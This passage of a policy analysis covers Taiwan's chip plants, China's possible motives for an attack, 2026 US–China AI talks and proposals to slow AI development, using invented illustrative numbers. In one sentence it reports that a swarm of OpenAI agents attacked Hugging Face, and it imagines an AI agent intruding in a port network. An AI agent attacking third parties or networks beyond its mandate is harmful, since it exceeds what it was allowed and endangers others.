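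How much the move to Arizona matters depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, the Arizona fabs will have contributed almost nothing, but an attack shortly beforehand would not delay it much either. If it arrives in the late 2030s, the new fabs will have had time to open. The worst case is AGI in the early 2030s, because an attack around 2028 or 2029 could then delay the project by a year or more, and the United States would not yet have other plants to fall back on.

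Hsiao's doubt is therefore a good reason not to rely on chips from Arizona in the next few years, but a weaker reason to stop building plants there, since nobody knows when or whether the competition will become decisive.

### What happens to the silicon shield

Moving fabs abroad could make Taiwan safer or less safe. It reduces what China would gain by cutting off American AI, but it might also give the United States less reason to defend the island.

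Taiwanese leaders have treated the chip industry as protection. In 2021 Tsai Ing-wen, then president, called it a "silicon shield" in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Taiwan's government has since accepted investment in America while resisting a large transfer of production. In February 2026 Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who had negotiated the trade deal, said it would be impossible to move 40% of Taiwan's chip capacity to the United States. TSMC is discussing a partnership with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any shared factory. 周 describes this as a way of keeping the technology and management in TSMC's hands.

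The earlier condition for an attack, *r* × *L* + *B* > *K*, can represent both effects. Suppose China values Taiwan at 60 and would lose 1,000 from American dominance. An attack would cut the chance of that dominance by three percentage points with the fabs in Taiwan, but by only one once many of them have moved. China would lose 20 in a war if the United States stayed out and 180 if it fought.

| Situation | Chance the US fights | China's gain from attacking | China's expected losses | Attack worthwhile? |
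|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs mostly in Taiwan | 50% | 90 | 100 | No |
| Fabs moved, US just as committed | 50% | 70 | 100 | No, by a wider margin |
| Fabs moved, US less committed | 35% | 70 | 76 | No, but barely |
| Fabs moved, US much less committed | 25% | 70 | 60 | Yes |

In this example, moving the fabs makes Taiwan safer as long as the chance of American intervention stays above about 38%. If Beijing does not fear American AI at all, *L* is zero and moving the fabs can only weaken deterrence. So someone who thinks China decides about Taiwan for purely political reasons has more reason to worry about the silicon shield than someone who thinks China might attack to stop AGI.

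It is unclear how much American support for Taiwan depends on chips. The United States was helping Taiwan defend itself long before Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, and Chinese control of Taiwan would threaten Japan and American bases no matter who made the world's chips. Protecting the chip supply is also a poor reason to join a war, since the fighting would probably wreck the fabs, but it is a better reason to prevent one. Trump has treated protection as something Taiwan should pay for, and a president who thinks this way might be less interested in defending Taiwan if its most valuable industry had already moved to Arizona.

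Any such loss would come slowly. TSMC is building more than twice as many advanced plants in Taiwan as abroad, and it expects to start making chips in Taiwan with its next process, A14, in 2028. The United States and most other countries will need Taiwan's chips for years. China's own reasons for restraint hardly change, because the Arizona plants do not replace the ordinary chips that Chinese factories buy from Taiwan.

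The danger is during the transition, because TSMC publishes its construction schedule and Chinese planners can estimate when an attack will stop being useful against American AI. Washington can make that date less important by strengthening Taiwan's defences before the Arizona fabs open. A public commitment to support Taiwan regardless of chips would also help, but strategic ambiguity limits how far Washington can go.

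### A supply chain that cannot be severed

In June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It promises a supply chain that "cannot be severed in times of conflict", and its definition of AI technology includes chips and servers. American policy now recognises, at least in principle, that war could cut off chip supplies.

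The instructions that follow mostly tell agencies to buy AI models from several companies and to make sure that no company or adversary can disable a system that American forces rely on. That last clause cannot be separated from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the aim as preventing "single points of failure" among vendors, the Miami Herald reported. But AI companies that all get their chips from TSMC still share a single point of failure.

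The memorandum mentions neither Taiwan nor any chip plant. Its most relevant instruction gave officials 90 days to draw up a plan for "adequate access to advanced computing resources", including new high-security computing centres. A good plan would include a source of chips for those centres in case China blockades Taiwan. Officials may have dealt with this in the classified annex that Trump also ordered.

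Computing centres that already have their chips would keep running during a blockade, so the government could secure the AI its forces use today fairly easily. Continuing to improve that AI during a long war would be much harder. The memorandum also promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Such language gives Beijing a reason to act while it can still cut the supply chain.

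### Three ways to build

American companies and officials could build data centres as fast as possible, build them but give priority to moving the supply chain out of danger, or slow down until the supply chain is safer.

The table compares these policies using the earlier stock-and-flow example, with the same starting stock of 10 million chips, target and software progress. Suppose the number of chips doubles each year if the United States builds fast, grows by 80% if it diversifies first, and grows by 40% if it slows down. After an attack on Taiwan, replacement plants take three years to open, or one year if the United States has diversified. The last three columns assume that any attack comes one year into the project.

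| Policy | Done without an attack | Done after an attack | Delay China causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build as fast as possible | 3.0 years | 4.5 years | 18 months |
| Diversify first | 3.2 years | 3.7 years | 5 to 6 months |
| Slow down | 4.0 years | 5.0 years | 12 months |

Diversifying chip production reduces the reward for an attack more than slowing down does, and the project also finishes sooner. Slowing down reduces the reward somewhat, because a project that is adding few chips loses less when the supply stops.

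In this example, however, diversifying delays the project by about three months if there is no attack and saves about nine and a half months if there is one. Judged only by its effect on the project's schedule, it is worthwhile only if an attack is more than about 24% likely in that period. The public evidence does not support a figure that high. If the chance is 5%, diversifying is worthwhile only if it delays the project by no more than about three weeks.

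Moving production to Arizona could still be justified if it makes an attack less likely, and its cost may be mostly financial. TSMC expects its plants abroad to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin over the next several years. On 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, that is $5 billion to $7 billion a year, some of it for plants outside the United States. If each percentage point of war risk means $106 billion in expected lost world output, lowering the annual chance of war by even a tenth of a point would be worth about $10.6 billion, more than the $7 billion. But if the move weakened American support for Taiwan enough to raise the chance of war, the same spending would do harm.

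Stockpiling finished AI chips is of limited use against a blockade of Taiwan, because chips already installed in data centres would survive it too. Stored chips do no work in the meantime and become outdated within a few years. A reserve makes more sense for spare parts, memory and the materials that American packaging plants would need to keep running. Unused chips are worth keeping mainly to replace ones that fail or that an enemy destroys.

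TSMC's second fab in Japan, due to make 3nm chips in 2028, would reduce the damage from a blockade of Taiwan, but a wider war could reach it. A fab in Texas would be safer. TSMC has sent a team to assess sites there, and Mencinger (2026) reported in *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings* that the company was considering a $22 billion plant.

Slowing down could also reduce Beijing's motive to attack by making American dominance look less imminent, an advantage the table leaves out. But the American fabs' schedule depends on demand for AI chips. If AI companies cut their orders sharply, TSMC would probably delay the later Arizona plants, and the United States could depend on Taiwan for longer. To keep the fabs on schedule, a government that wanted a slower AI buildout for the sake of peace would therefore have to pay for them itself or guarantee orders for their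 chips.

The risk of war over Taiwan is a good reason to prioritise packaging and server assembly over a seventh or eighth Arizona fab, and for AI companies to pay extra for chips that never pass through Taiwan. It is not a good enough reason to stop building ordinary data centres. The case for waiting is stronger for a project openly aimed at superintelligence, because Beijing would most want to stop that project, and starting it around 2028 would expose it when the most chips are at risk.

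## The US–China AI talks of 2026 and proposals to slow down together

In 2026 the United States and China resumed official talks on AI after a two-year gap. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the talks at summits where Xi also pressed Trump on Taiwan, so progress on one subject could set back the other.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

When Trump visited Beijing in May, Xi told him that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries and that mishandling it would bring "clashes and even conflicts", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The ministry's account left out AI, but five days later the ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's list of results,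 *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), mostly covers trade and leaves out both AI and Taiwan.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides would agree on best practices to keep "non-state" actors, such as criminals and terrorists, from exploiting the most powerful models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the renewed interest to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown flaws in software. Trump and Xi signed nothing. Trump told reporters only that they had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*.

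The previous talks, in Geneva in May 2024, had gone badly. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political officials, so the conversation drifted towards trade and politics. Joe Biden and Xi still agreed later that year that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The Chinese government calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI dialogue", and the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree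 to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name is mostly branding. It might still do some harm, because Chinese planners who fear a decisive American lead will not be reassured to hear Washington describe today's technology that way.

On 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that Trump and Xi's next meeting would advance the dialogue.

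That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted an hour. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship but gave no details or timetable, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about AI, but press coverage of the summit reported no separate round of the dialogue and no binding agreement on AI. Three days earlier Washington had tightened its controls on chips, a subject that China left out of its account of the meeting. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese academic, thinks Xi wanted to keep talking and drag things out.

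### What a channel for AI incidents could prevent

The incident channel could make spillover less likely by giving each government a way to explain an AI system's behaviour before the other retaliates. Such behaviour is a realistic concern, since a swarm of OpenAI's agents has already attacked the company Hugging Face.

Suppose that, during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials find an American AI agent in the network of a port facing the island. They think there is a 30% chance that Washington sent it. Washington would always call to explain if it hadn't sent the agent, but it might make the same call 70% of the time if it had. After the call, the officials should still think there is a 23% chance that Washington sent it.

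If Washington also sent technical records that a guilty government could forge only one time in ten, that chance would fall to about 3%. The channel would therefore work much better if engineers on both sides had agreed beforehand what evidence to share. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing could help them reach that agreement, as long as the participants understand the technology. MacCarthy and Schonander want both countries to send technical experts along with senior officials, to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks.

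The dialogue could do less about the fear of a sudden American lead. Bessent talks about testing models before their release, but the models most likely to produce such a lead are those a company uses privately to speed up its own research. The United States also intends to keep its lead. In May Bessent called doing so "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

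If Bessent is right about Beijing's motive, Chinese leaders are worried about American AI but are seeking reassurance through talks, which is much safer than seeking leverage in the Taiwan Strait. But talks that leave the American lead unchanged will remove only part of that worry.

The channel and the dialogue do not change China's claim to Taiwan or the location of the chip plants. They are meant to prevent misunderstandings, so they cannot stop a deliberate blockade. In September the two countries' armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This may matter more for Taiwan than anything the leaders agreed on AI, because Chinese and American ships and aircraft already operate close together there.

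### Trading AI cooperation for Taiwan

At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that prudence on Taiwan would "lay a solid foundation for China-U.S. strategic cooperation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Xi urges Trump to oppose Taiwan independence, cooperate on AI at summit*. He also argued there that the two countries had more reason to cooperate on AI than to compete. He did not publicly offer cooperation on AI in exchange for prudence on Taiwan.

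The clearest sign of bargaining came after Trump's May visit, when he held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion and called it a "very good negotiating chip", according to Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026). American allies in Asia worried that he might soften his support for Taiwan in return for economic gains. That suggests he would be more likely to trade that support for soybean or aircraft deals than for anything to do with AI.

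A deal that included AI is still possible. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), Beijing's aims in May included heading off new export controls and encouraging Washington to "manage" Taiwan's behaviour. China could therefore pursue both in one negotiation.

Under such a deal, cooperation on AI might make Beijing less afraid of American dominance, but fewer weapons for Taiwan would reduce China's losses in an attack. The table applies the earlier condition for an attack to invented numbers, with Beijing valuing Taiwan at 60.

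| Situation | Gain from hindering American dominance | Total gain from attacking | China's losses from war | Attack worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50 | 110 | 115 | No, but barely |
| AI cooperation only | 30 | 90 | 115 | No, by a wider margin |
| AI cooperation in return for no arms sales | 30 | 90 | 85 | Yes |

In this example, halting arms sales cuts China's losses by 30, so the trade makes Taiwan safer only if cooperation reduces the gain from hindering American dominance by more than 30. The evidence suggests that Beijing's decisions about Taiwan are mainly political. If its leaders hardly think about American AI, cooperation on AI would do little to deter them, and losing the weapons would matter a lot.

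China also has its own reasons to keep powerful models away from terrorists and under human control, so the United States should not have to make concessions to get its help with either. The risk of war supports the advice in the Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington*, which argues that the United States should base arms sales to Taiwan on the island's security needs and American law, and keep them out of any negotiation with Beijing.

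Verbal concessions are harder to judge. Xi now wants the United States to say that it opposes Taiwanese independence, which goes further than his request in May, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese leader Xi's US visit delivers few breakthroughs* (2026). Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States "does not support" independence, according to China's official account, as reported in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026).

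A statement of opposition could reduce the risk of war if it convinced Beijing that it would not lose the island by waiting. It could also increase the risk if Beijing concluded from it that America was less likely to fight. A president who made the statement while holding back weapons would give Beijing good reason to think so.

Linking AI talks to Taiwan could also make the AI channel useless. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cut off several military channels with the United States. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to the island. If Beijing treated the AI channel the same way, it would be cut off in a Taiwan crisis, when both governments would need it most.

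The language of the summits makes this more likely. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations warned in May that Beijing could describe American steps to deter a conflict as violating the "strategic stability" the two leaders had just endorsed. The action plan they promised in Shenzhen could give China another text to cite when objecting to arms sales.

### Proposals to slow down and proposals to avoid a war

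The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed in September. Amodei's main concern was losing control of AI.

Researchers who start from the danger of war mostly do not propose slowing down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends four things:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would avoid using AI in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others.
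- American intelligence agencies would learn as much as possible about foreign AI programmes.
- The United States would keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
- Americans would prepare for AI-enabled attacks and accidents, and would protect the AI industry by dispersing, hiding and defending its facilities.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small and uneven steps, so neither country could suddenly dominate the other. He thinks leaders on both sides will probably notice this and stay calm. But he accepts that they might act rashly if they believed an advantage would arrive suddenly.

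If both countries followed his plan, each government would hide its own facilities while trying to find the other's, and the better they hid them, the less either would know about the other. Counting chips at sites that both sides openly declared would fit better with his call for reassurance.

Mazarr writes about preventive war but never mentions Taiwan. His promise would protect Taiwan only if it covered chip plants and the ships and aircraft that carry their products.

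Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy also aims to deter a conflict fuelled by AI. It would make the AI industry more resilient and prepare the United States to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their published summary does not mention Taiwan, but defences against Chinese drone or missile attacks would be useful there whether or not anyone built AGI.

MacCarthy and Schonander discuss several proposals that fall between quiet technical talks and a slowdown. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, would seek agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI and "modest constraints" on American AI, while keeping strict export controls. Paul Triolo, the critic of those controls, wants a mechanism for managing crises, with red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, autonomous military escalation and the theft of models.

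MacCarthy and Schonander think these plans ask for too much too soon. They recommend what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each country shares its methods and adopts safeguards for its own reasons, without waiting for the other.

| Proposal | Would it slow AI? | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel technical talks (MacCarthy and Schonander) | No | Misuse and unreliable AI |
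| Red lines (Triolo) | Only if they restrict development | Crises, cyberattacks and misuse |
| Agreed constraints (McGuire) | Somewhat, and China more | Unsafe AI |
| Promises not to attack, plus resilience (Mazarr) | No | Preventive war and misuse |
| AGI Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | No | War and loss of American options |
| Limits on pace (Amodei) | Yes | Loss of control |

Triolo's red lines would probably do the most to reduce the risk of war over Taiwan, if the governments could agree on them. A rule that no AI may start or widen an attack without a human order would apply directly to drones and missiles around the island. It could extend the understanding on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi reached in 2024. The current leaders of both countries say they want humans in control, but neither has agreed to any verification.

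### Would a slowdown make war less likely?

A joint slowdown would help most if it narrowed the gap China expects or gave the United States time to reduce its dependence on Taiwan. In the earlier illustration, the number of chips American AI needs from Taiwan peaks in 2029 and 2030 and then falls. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2030, a three-year delay would move the peak of China's fear to a time when a blockade would achieve less.

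However, a slowdown that sharply reduced chip orders could delay TSMC's Arizona plants. A limit on the most dangerous work, such as letting AI systems do AI research without human researchers, would avoid this problem because companies could keep buying chips for ordinary uses.

A slowdown that kept the American lead intact would only give Beijing longer to worry, so to reduce the risk of war it would also need to come with some assurance about how the United States would use that lead.

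### Who would hold back first

Trump is the most immediate obstacle. He has dismissed calls to "pace the frontier", and in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi said at the same summit that AI should always remain under human control and that China and the US should work together to prevent its misuse. Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026) reports that he also wanted the two countries to use their strengths in AI instead of "guarding against each other".

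An American official might interpret Xi's last request as a polite way of asking for chips. Xi's words commit China to very little, but they weaken the claim that Beijing would refuse any discussion of restraint. Washington could easily test that claim by proposing something specific, such as a joint rule on human control of weapons.

The fear that restraint would only help China is still a good reason not to stop alone. Mazarr, who is trying to prevent a war, agrees that the United States has to keep investing. Critics of the talks also suspect that China would use them to gain an advantage, and Semafor reports that the disagreement does not follow party lines. Exchanging testing methods would give away less than slowing American companies, but it could still reveal what American models can do.

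Verification is the hardest problem. If a secret project needed three years to succeed and inspectors had a 20% chance of finding it each year, they would have only a 49% chance of catching it in time. With a 50% chance each year, that would rise to about 88%. A renewable one-year pause would be less risky than a long one, because a side that cheated could gain only a year's head start before the other side had to decide whether to continue.

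Inspections can also create a military risk specific to Taiwan. If Chinese inspectors knew how many chips American companies had installed and how many were in storage, Chinese planners could estimate how long a blockade would have to last before it slowed American AI. Sharing the total computing power used in the largest training runs, after some delay, would reveal less about stockpiles but would be harder for China to trust.

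The trust dilemma in "The Manhattan Trap" suggests that imperfect verification may be enough if both countries fear the race more than they fear being cheated. Trump's statements suggest that, at least for now, he does not fear the race more.

### What the risk of war implies for cooperation

The risk of war is a strong reason for inexpensive cooperation. Suppose there is a 50% chance over ten years that a serious AI incident coincides with a crisis over Taiwan, and a 2% chance that such a coincidence leads to war. Together, these add one percentage point to the risk of war. If a working channel prevented a third of those wars, it would save about $35 billion in expected lost output, using the earlier figure of $106 billion per percentage point. Staffing the channel would cost a tiny fraction of that.

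The risk of war alone is a weaker reason to slow AI down. Bloomberg's estimates imply that the world produces about $110 trillion a year. If advanced AI would add 0.5% to that, delaying it by a year would cost about $550 billion. To justify that cost, a slowdown would have to reduce the chance of war by more than five percentage points, or by about 2.7 points if a war also killed a million people, with deaths valued as before. Few people expect the race to add that much risk. The case for slowing down therefore has to rest mainly on the danger of losing control of AI, with the risk of war as an additional reason.

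Washington should be able to talk to Beijing about AI without offering anything on Taiwan. RAND researchers expect that "at least some degree of cooperation" would leave both countries better able to avoid an unwanted war over AGI, but add that cooperation will need deliberate diplomacy. On Taiwan, that means a US–China agreement to keep the AI and military channels open during disputes over the island, including those about arms sales. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could name the officials who will handle communications on the AI channel and promise that neither side will suspend it.
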